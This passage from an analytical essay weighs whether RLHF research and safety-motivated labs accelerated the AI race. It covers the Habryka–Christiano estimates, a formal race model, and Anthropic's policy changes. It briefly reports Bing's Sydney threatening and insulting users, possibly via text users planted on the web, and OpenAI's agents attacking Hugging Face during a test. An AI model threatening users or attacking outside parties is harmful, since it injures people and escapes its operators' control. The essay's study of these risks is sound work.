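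A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and supervised their raters more closely. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of their advantage.

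InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost any written instruction. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT the same way, starting from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished its initial training in early 2022. The main change was in the data, which now included whole conversations that trainers wrote, playing both the user and the assistant.

Christiano had intended RLHF as a first step. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it to act in ways that people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge to have good consequences. He expected this to cause problems eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible harm. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in its later problems. He hoped a working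 version would lead researchers to work on more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

### The case against the research

The critic who blamed RLHF for the arms race between Google and Microsoft was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. His argument has five premises:

- safety researchers developed RLHF for safety reasons;
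- RLHF was what made ChatGPT a successful product;
- ChatGPT drew money and competitors into AI;
- the money and competition brought dangerous systems closer;
- without the safety researchers, RLHF or something equally good would have come much later.

Even if all five are true, the research has negative efficacy only if the lost time added more risk than the research removed.

The first premise is largely right. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their work. They and the other teams also wanted to make models work better. For some of them the two aims were closely connected, because making RLHF attractive to companies was part of the safety plan. Ouyang and colleagues wanted an alignment method that barely reduced performance, since people would otherwise have a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

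### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

The InstructGPT experiments are the best evidence that RLHF made language models more useful. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

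These figures measure the combined effect of demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, and InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. The reward model's formula converts win rates into differences in score, which put InstructGPT 1.7 points ahead of GPT-3 and 1.0 point ahead of the demonstrations-only model. Reinforcement learning therefore supplied a little over half of the improvement, though this estimate is rough because it assumes that preferences add up from one comparison to the next. Users could also get much better answers from GPT-3 without further training. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%.

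The gains in safety were less consistent. InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of answers that were supposed to rely only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness first whenever it conflicted with avoiding harm.

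RLHF did little for GPT-3's underlying abilities. It lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, and researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training into the RLHF process. If RLHF sped up AI development, it probably did so by making models easier to sell.

Comparing two models that OpenAI offered to software developers comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on demonstrations and on model-written answers that reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons of the two and considered the improvement real but modest. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive as a conversation partner, but ChatGPT struck him as clearly better on the day it came out.

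Neither observation is a careful test, and OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. Because both models learned from human ratings, comparing them can show what reinforcement learning added, but not how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without ratings.

Christiano gave more weight to the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had aimed its earlier models mainly at developers, but anyone could talk to ChatGPT for free. He thought the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and that a chatbot trained only on good sample dialogues would have had much the same effect. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, agreed in part. He said developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year before ChatGPT, but that OpenAI had also brought ChatGPT closer to what people wanted.

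Meta's earlier failures with language models make it harder to credit ChatGPT's success to its chat interface alone. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped months before ChatGPT's release, and that Meta had withdrawn another language project, Galactica, after three days. Some OpenAI employees expected that a chatbot built on an old model would seem boring. Meta's failures don't isolate the effect of RLHF, however, because its underlying models were different too.

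Habryka saw stronger evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which appeared in February 2023. It threatened some users, called others liars and told one that it loved him. In a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues without RLHF. He later added that this had been confirmed. Habryka took Sydney as an example of what a company gets from the next best method after RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable.

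Sydney's behaviour may have other explanations. One commenter thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Habryka found this plausible but remained sceptical and offered a bet. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find. The claim about its training is also uncertain, because the New Yorker later reported that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, and Gwern could not tell whether Microsoft had done this before the launch or only after the trouble began.

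Sydney shows that a more powerful model can make a worse product, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT succeeded merely by revealing how good the models had become. How a company trains a chatbot clearly matters a great deal, but nobody had tested a well-made supervised chatbot against ChatGPT under the same conditions, so Habryka's claim that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success remains a guess. An article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website (2023) went further, crediting RLHF more than any other advance with making chatbots mainstream, but it offered no such comparison either.

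### What ChatGPT did to investment

ChatGPT was one of the fastest-growing software products ever, even by the lower estimate of its early audience. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), some estimates gave it 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its launch. The Khaleej Times article recounts that two people with knowledge of the figures told reporters it had more than 30 million users after two months.

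Microsoft quickly made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and began building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing. MIT Technology Review reported that Google hurried to release a chatbot based on LaMDA. Google had announced LaMDA in 2021, so ChatGPT changed Google's plans for releasing a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

It is harder to know how much of Microsoft's investment was due to ChatGPT. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and saw GPT-4 before the public did, so it had other reasons to make a deal. ChatGPT's clearest effect was to convince large companies that they had to compete publicly and soon.

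### Habryka's and Christiano's numbers

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable. He argued that GPT-3, better chips, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the Transformer could also be credited with the boom, and that if each received credit on Habryka's scale, the total would be many times the actual investment.

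Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total could vary by about half with market conditions and the success of products, and that products accounted for half of that variation. By these estimates, $50 billion to $125 billion of investment depended on the success of products. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of this to match his figure of $10 billion, which seemed fair to him for the most successful AI product so far.

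Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion would be only 2% to 5% of such a total, and Christiano was happy to accept that. But their agreement depends on the total being so large. Another commenter doubted that companies could hire fast enough to spend that much, and guessed that the major companies would invest a total of about $50 billion. On that estimate, $10 billion would be a 20% increase, which is much harder to believe but would also matter much more.

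The two men still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring AGI. Christiano thought an increase of 2% to 5% would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His estimate for the whole ChatGPT release was one to four weeks. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and would therefore speed it up three to five times as much. That would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten, but Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

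| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion | Habryka's guess |
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | Habryka's guess |
| Increase in investment | 2–5% | Arithmetic on the two guesses above |
| Greater effect of this money on progress towards AGI | 3–5 times | Habryka's guess |
| Time lost through the release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka's guess |
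| Time lost through the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano's guess |
| Time lost through Christiano's own work at OpenAI | a few days | Christiano's "wild guess" |

None of these figures is based on measurement. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his early work on training language models as well as RLHF. He thought this work might have put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, but not among the top ten.

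The guesses still help show how large the harm could be. If we again assume that each year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, losing 16 weeks adds about 0.15 points, and on Habryka's view RLHF would be responsible for roughly half of that. Losing a few days adds less than 0.01 points.

Counting weeks also leaves out part of Habryka's worry. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and that regulation would be much harder once both had committed to AI. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more than they hurt the large companies.

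### Whether others would have done it

Christiano's main defence was that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. The idea was not unique to OpenAI's safety researchers. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and said their contribution was to make the approach work with modern deep learning. Ziegler and colleagues listed experiments by other groups that used human judgements to train translation and dialogue systems. They also noted that another team had independently trained a summarisation model with a reward learned from human ratings at about the same time.

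Those projects were small, and none led to a popular chatbot. Habryka said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, and he overlooked DeepMind, which presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started the larger project on language models at OpenAI, was by then at DeepMind and worked on Sparrow, so Sparrow is poor evidence of what people unconnected with the original group would have done.

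Christiano also argued that ChatGPT did not depend on his group. John Schulman, whose team built it, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano was confident that Schulman would have used RLHF anyway or found something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had warned him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use.

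OpenAI published RLHF for language models in 2019, with code for a small version, and described InstructGPT in detail in March 2022. Google and Meta could have copied the method well before ChatGPT, which suggests that inventing it was not the main obstacle to a commercial product. They probably lacked a good enough model for some of that time, or did not see how many people would want the product. This supports Christiano's view that others would have taken up RLHF once it became profitable. It also suggests that ChatGPT's success did more to start the race than the research papers did, because it showed competitors the demand.

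If others would soon have done the work, its benefit shrinks too. Christiano's answer was that OpenAI's safety researchers started before RLHF mattered commercially. That gave them several years to study and build on the method, while the first successful product might have arrived only months sooner. Under those conditions, a project can bring forward safety research by much more than it brings forward the race.

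He conceded that the early start was less useful than he had hoped. Most follow-up work did not succeed with models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with models of several billion parameters, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have worked on something else and waited for companies to develop RLHF. He regarded this as the best argument that the work had little effect, and it weakens his case for a large benefit more than it supports the case for a large harm.

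### Holding back a useful method

Christiano also objected to slowing AI by keeping it from doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. He thought holding RLHF back would have created an overhang.

The comparison with taxes is a reasonable warning against making AI less useful as a general strategy, because most ways of doing so annoy everyone and teach researchers nothing. But it doesn't show that releasing ChatGPT was harmless. Someone could accept the comparison and still think OpenAI should have studied RLHF without releasing a free chatbot to the public. Christiano himself thought it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", and doubted only whether the effect was as large as Habryka claimed.

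### What happened after ChatGPT

Other companies adopted preference training quickly. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of models that included chatbots trained with RLHF. By that September, less than ten months after ChatGPT's launch, the article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center website said the technique was driving AI development across the industry. This speed shows that the method was easy to reproduce once companies wanted it, but it is weaker evidence of how soon they would have wanted it without ChatGPT.

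Researchers also found simpler substitutes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning. In place of a reward, the method uses the quantity from the drift penalty, β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. Training raises this quantity for the answer people preferred, relative to the one they rejected, using the same loss function as before. In tests on summaries and short dialogues, the method matched or beat RLHF with PPO. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes two further variants, one of which replaces comparisons with a judgement of whether each answer is desirable.

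These methods make it seem less likely that a good chatbot required reinforcement learning. But they cannot show what would have happened without the safety researchers, because the methods came later and build on the same work with human preferences.

An alternative to RLHF that predates ChatGPT is better evidence. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person comments on an answer, the model writes several revisions, and a scoring function picks the one that best follows the comments. The model then learns from the chosen revisions through ordinary supervised training. This method needs a large model. On a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 followed the feedback 38.5% of the time with 175 billion parameters and about 1% of the time with 1.3 billion. So as models improved, companies would have had more ways to make them follow instructions, with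 or without RLHF.

Much of the progress in 2025 and 2026 came from a different kind of reinforcement learning. Companies trained reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and rewarded correct answers instead of ones people liked. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed in January 2025 that this could produce strong reasoning without any training on human preferences. Nobody has a good estimate of how much each kind of training contributed. Experience with RLHF may have made the newer methods easier to develop, but a critic who blames RLHF for reasoning models would have to show that it did.

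AI has become a much larger business since the 2023 dispute. OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion a year in 2025, when Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent several hundred billion dollars on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI. By then customers were paying for systems that could do far more than the first ChatGPT. This growth fits Christiano's view that investment mostly follows what the models can do and would have come without ChatGPT. It also fits the possibility that ChatGPT started the same boom several months early, so the size of the boom doesn't show how much time was lost.

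## Did safety-motivated companies intensify the race?

Preference training was one method that safety researchers developed. Critics make a broader charge about the companies themselves: that people who feared an AI catastrophe founded and funded the leading developers, and made a catastrophe more likely by doing so. The argument has four premises:

- concern about AI risk helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic;
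- each of them added a serious competitor;
- more competitors, or closer ones, lead companies to put less effort into safety;
- the companies' better practices do not make up for this.

### Why people who feared AI set out to build it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg said in an interview the next year that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI catastrophe, introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first funder. Google bought the company in 2014.

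OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Its founders' early emails came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of nonprofit, which would support regulation. They announced OpenAI that December. A few months later, Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, wrote that they shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would create an AI dictatorship, but that they didn't want Musk to be able to become a dictator either.

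The two sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to publish, so the record is incomplete. The emails are still better evidence of motive than later interviews, because the founders wrote them privately and before anyone blamed them for a race. They suggest that the founders worried at least as much about who would control AI as about whether it would be safe.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led a group of OpenAI employees who left and started the company in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he had come to believe that developers could change the size of the risk by building AI carefully. The plan was for Anthropic to publish safety methods that other companies could adopt, attract talented people through responsible practices, and tell the public about the dangers. He calls this a "race to the top" and says the aim was to make the overall risk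 lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. This directly denies that founding the company raised the risk. Amodei had a strong interest in that conclusion, since he published the piece eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

Concern about AI risk clearly contributed to all three companies. Altman wrote in 2023, perhaps partly to tease, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Each new group distrusted the existing leaders, then became a rival that worried the next group. Musk started another company, xAI, in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI.

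### The grant to OpenAI

Safety-minded donors helped too. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would let Karnofsky encourage alignment research and help oversee safety and governance. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

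Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In its published case, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI or intensify competition. It did mention a concern that OpenAI's early strategy of spreading AI widely might turn out to be dangerous.

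Some critics worried less about the money OpenAI received from Open Philanthropy than about the endorsement. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that OpenAI mainly gained the social backing of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's endorsement could have drawn safety-minded engineers to OpenAI, where some of them would work on capabilities.

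OpenAI was already more than a year old at the time of the grant. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter who had reread correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The commenter thought OpenAI would most likely have had to raise money sooner without it than it did in 2019.

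Another participant replied that money buys chances of a breakthrough. He imagined an urn from which each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. OpenAI later disclosed that it had received roughly $135 million in donations as a nonprofit. Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the remaining donations would pay for 105 draws, giving a 65% chance of at least one success. The other 30 draws would raise the chance to 74%. But OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, and if it could have obtained that much, Open Philanthropy's 30 draws would have made almost no difference. The first commenter also rejected the analogy, because the investors he had seen fund a similar laboratory responded to smaller milestones and a good story. The grant probably had a small effect on OpenAI's speed, though not necessarily a negligible one.

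The effect of the board seat is just as hard to judge. When Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four remaining directors. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said that he made room for safety concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By 2023 the board included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, and that year it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days and Toner lost her seat. Any influence the grant had bought wasn't enough to control the company in a serious conflict.

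### How much sooner AI came

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all became serious competitors. DeepMind now leads Google's AI work, and Alberto's 2026 newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up.

Anthropic's founders did some of their most important work for the race before they started the company. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei, while at OpenAI, wanted to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. For GPT-3, he insisted on using all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when people considered a few dozen chips a lot. Several colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually.

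One critic of Anthropic's founders guesses that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years earlier. He points out that after GPT-3, researchers at Google and Meta asked for the resources to build very large models, but their leaders mostly refused until ChatGPT appeared. Someone who called the Open Philanthropy grant quite likely the funder's best ever also guessed that people with similar motives working at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by six months to three years. He added that most of them would have worked there without the grant, and that his estimate was higher than other people's.

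These figures are much larger than Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT, partly because they cover years of work by many people. If each year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, as in the earlier illustration, losing six months adds 0.25 points to the risk and losing three years adds 1.5. Nobody has measured any of these effects. The estimate for ChatGPT is also for a product, and a chatbot that arrives three years early does not necessarily bring AGI three years closer.

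Amodei himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of models that weak was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. On that view, which resembles Christiano's, starting the race early did limited damage, much less than anything that makes it harder to slow down now.

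### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, proposed a simple model of why competition might reduce safety.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' choices have no further effect.

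A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When µ is high, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5% of the time and succeed in 90% of those cases, which raises its expected value to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both choose 0.5, where neither can gain by changing. If one then dropped to 0.4, it would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected value would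 fall from 0.25 to 0.24. At 0.5, the risk of disaster is 50%, and both teams are worse off than at complete safety.

More generally, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a higher chance of disaster, by ε, in the 1/n of cases which the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

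s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With three teams, s is one-third and the risk is 67%. Adding the third team leaves the benefit of cutting corners unchanged, since the gain in the chance of winning is still ε/µ, but each team now expects to win less often and so suffers less from its own lack of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster with µ at 1:

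| What each team knows | Hostility (e) | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 63% |
| Everybody's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 53% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk, and at best it completely removes the incentive to cut corners. Adding a team usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. For example, when the importance of skill (µ) is 10 and hostility (e) is 1, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.7%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

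In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. Companies can't choose that ignorance, because they know a lot about their own systems, but they can choose whether to reveal their progress to one another. When µ is 1, revealing it doesn't change the risk at high hostility and lowers it at moderate hostility. When µ is 10 and hostility (e) is 1, revealing it raises the risk for two teams from 1.3% to 9.7%, because a strong leader that knows a rival is close behind will take risks it would otherwise avoid.

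### Adding a careful team

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same incentives, so their model contains no especially careful company. In a small extension of the model, one team always chooses complete safety, and the others know this and respond in their own interests. With µ and e set to 1 and no team aware of any team's capability, including its own, the risks are as follows.

| Teams in the race | Risk of disaster |
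|---|---|
| One ordinary team | 0% |
| One ordinary team and one careful team | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams and one careful team | 50% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% |

A careful newcomer raises the risk of catastrophe if it gives a lone developer its first rival, because the developer then has a reason to hurry. If two ordinary teams are already racing, the newcomer makes almost no difference, because they continue much as before and the newcomer wins only about 4% of the time. If it takes the place of a third ordinary team, it greatly reduces the risk.

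The argument depends heavily on who else would have been racing. It is strongest against the founding of OpenAI, if Google would otherwise have had no close rival for several years. It is weaker against Anthropic, which entered when OpenAI and Google were already building large language models. But no real company is as careful as the one in this extension, and a newcomer that cuts corners under pressure does more harm than a careful one.

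### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out when powerful AI will arrive. A new company may bring that date closer by raising money and publishing research, and critics have to add this harm separately. The model also treats the teams' capabilities as independent, although Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and weakened it by leaving.

In the model, safety only slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, readers discussing the paper pointed out that some kinds of safety make a system work better, and suggested adding a government regulator. Both changes would alter the results. For example, preference training made OpenAI's models easier to sell, and a company has less reason to cut safety work that helps it sell its products. A regulator that fined careless teams would also give them less reason to cut safety.

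The teams in the model also make only one choice each, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release many models and can learn from their own and other companies' accidents. They can also reach agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend along with mergers and efforts to build trust. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to start helping it. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in late 2026.

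Finally, hostility in the model applies only to a rival that succeeds without a disaster. This fits the founders' emails quite well, since they feared what Hassabis or Musk might do with an AI that worked. Those fears may have been reasonable, so a single dominant developer could be dangerous. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Anyone who counts a human takeover as a catastrophe therefore has to subtract this benefit from the harm from extra competitors.

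### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Supporters of Anthropic claim that it changes how other companies behave. Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though his only evidence is his own experience. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates will praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people.

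A better example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model would need if it had them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for this, since governments were asking for such policies at the same time, most visibly around the AI safety summit that Britain held that November, but it did give the other companies a policy to copy.

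A careful company can also study the strongest models from the inside. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. It is less clear that a company has to lead the field to do this. Anthropic did useful safety research without leading the field when it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back for that research, releasing it in March 2023, after ChatGPT.

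Influence over the law is another possible benefit. A successful AI company may persuade legislators who would ignore an activist. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. But a company's interests can distort what it asks for or how it complies. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy separately, as if only the scaling policy were real.

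The remaining defence is that others would have raced anyway. Karnofsky thinks that staying away from AI companies would slow progress only slightly. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that whatever company would exist in OpenAI's place would care less about these risks, and he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. In the extended model, this would mean that a more careful team replaced an ordinary one.

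Supporters have some difficulty making all these claims at once. If competing with Anthropic for staff and customers leads rivals to copy its safety practices, it probably also leads them to build models faster. Amodei accepts this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz takes the acceleration as a reason not to run both races, since he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. A company slightly behind the leaders might keep much of its influence and do less to speed them up, though it would have less money and weaker models to study.

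### Anthropic's policy and a resignation

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

This is close to what happens in the race model when all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leading team's safety level is then its lead divided by e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and only a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. The rewritten policy supports the critics because it makes a safety commitment depend on how close the competition is, so the commitment is weakest when the race is most intense. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax some of its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system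 without comparable safeguards, so companies evidently can copy one another's exceptions as well as their precautions.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that a pause by Anthropic would have achieved little while other companies continued. The new version also introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Mowshowitz finds the leading companies' reports valuable because they often contain facts that are very alarming or embarrassing to the company. But publishing reports doesn't make a company pause, which the old pledge was at least meant to do.

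Demands for a slower pace grew over the summer. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei linked to it when he used the same phrase in his September essay. Anthropic was not the first to make this demand, which weakens its claim to have led the way. But a letter doesn't oblige any company to do anything, and someone still had to act first.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested, so he seems to have given up a good deal of money. Alberto thinks that Coxon's resignation and the post announcing it made safety concerns mainstream. The resignation shows that at least one person inside the company had become very worried, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's existence raises the risk. Other employees saw similar information and stayed,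 though many had a financial reason to stay. Supporters could count the episode in Anthropic's favour, since people listened to Coxon partly because he had worked there.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that companies must slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and partly because of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

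- every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first part of the plan. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The White House later advocated similar steps in an accord with leading AI companies.

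This is the best example so far of a race to the top, because a rival publicly matched a specific commitment soon after Anthropic made it. But OpenAI also had its own reasons, since its agents had caused the incident. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Altman saying that slowing down had already been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Altman might have invited evaluators in without Amodei's essay, though perhaps not as soon or with as much access.

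Anthropic then largely kept its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, received office space, company computers and access to internal tools in October. They could publish their findings without prior approval, with limited redactions. Mowshowitz argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided full employee access, because both want to protect their intellectual property.

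A company also gives up much less by letting in evaluators than by slowing down. In November, METR published a separate review, begun before the essay. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic had removed details of what was driving the increase, both for commercial reasons and because the details might show others how to go faster. The review supports the critics, since one of the most safety-minded companies was speeding up while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It also supports Amodei's claim that outsiders need access, because without that access they would have had no independent figure for the increase.

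### The delay in November

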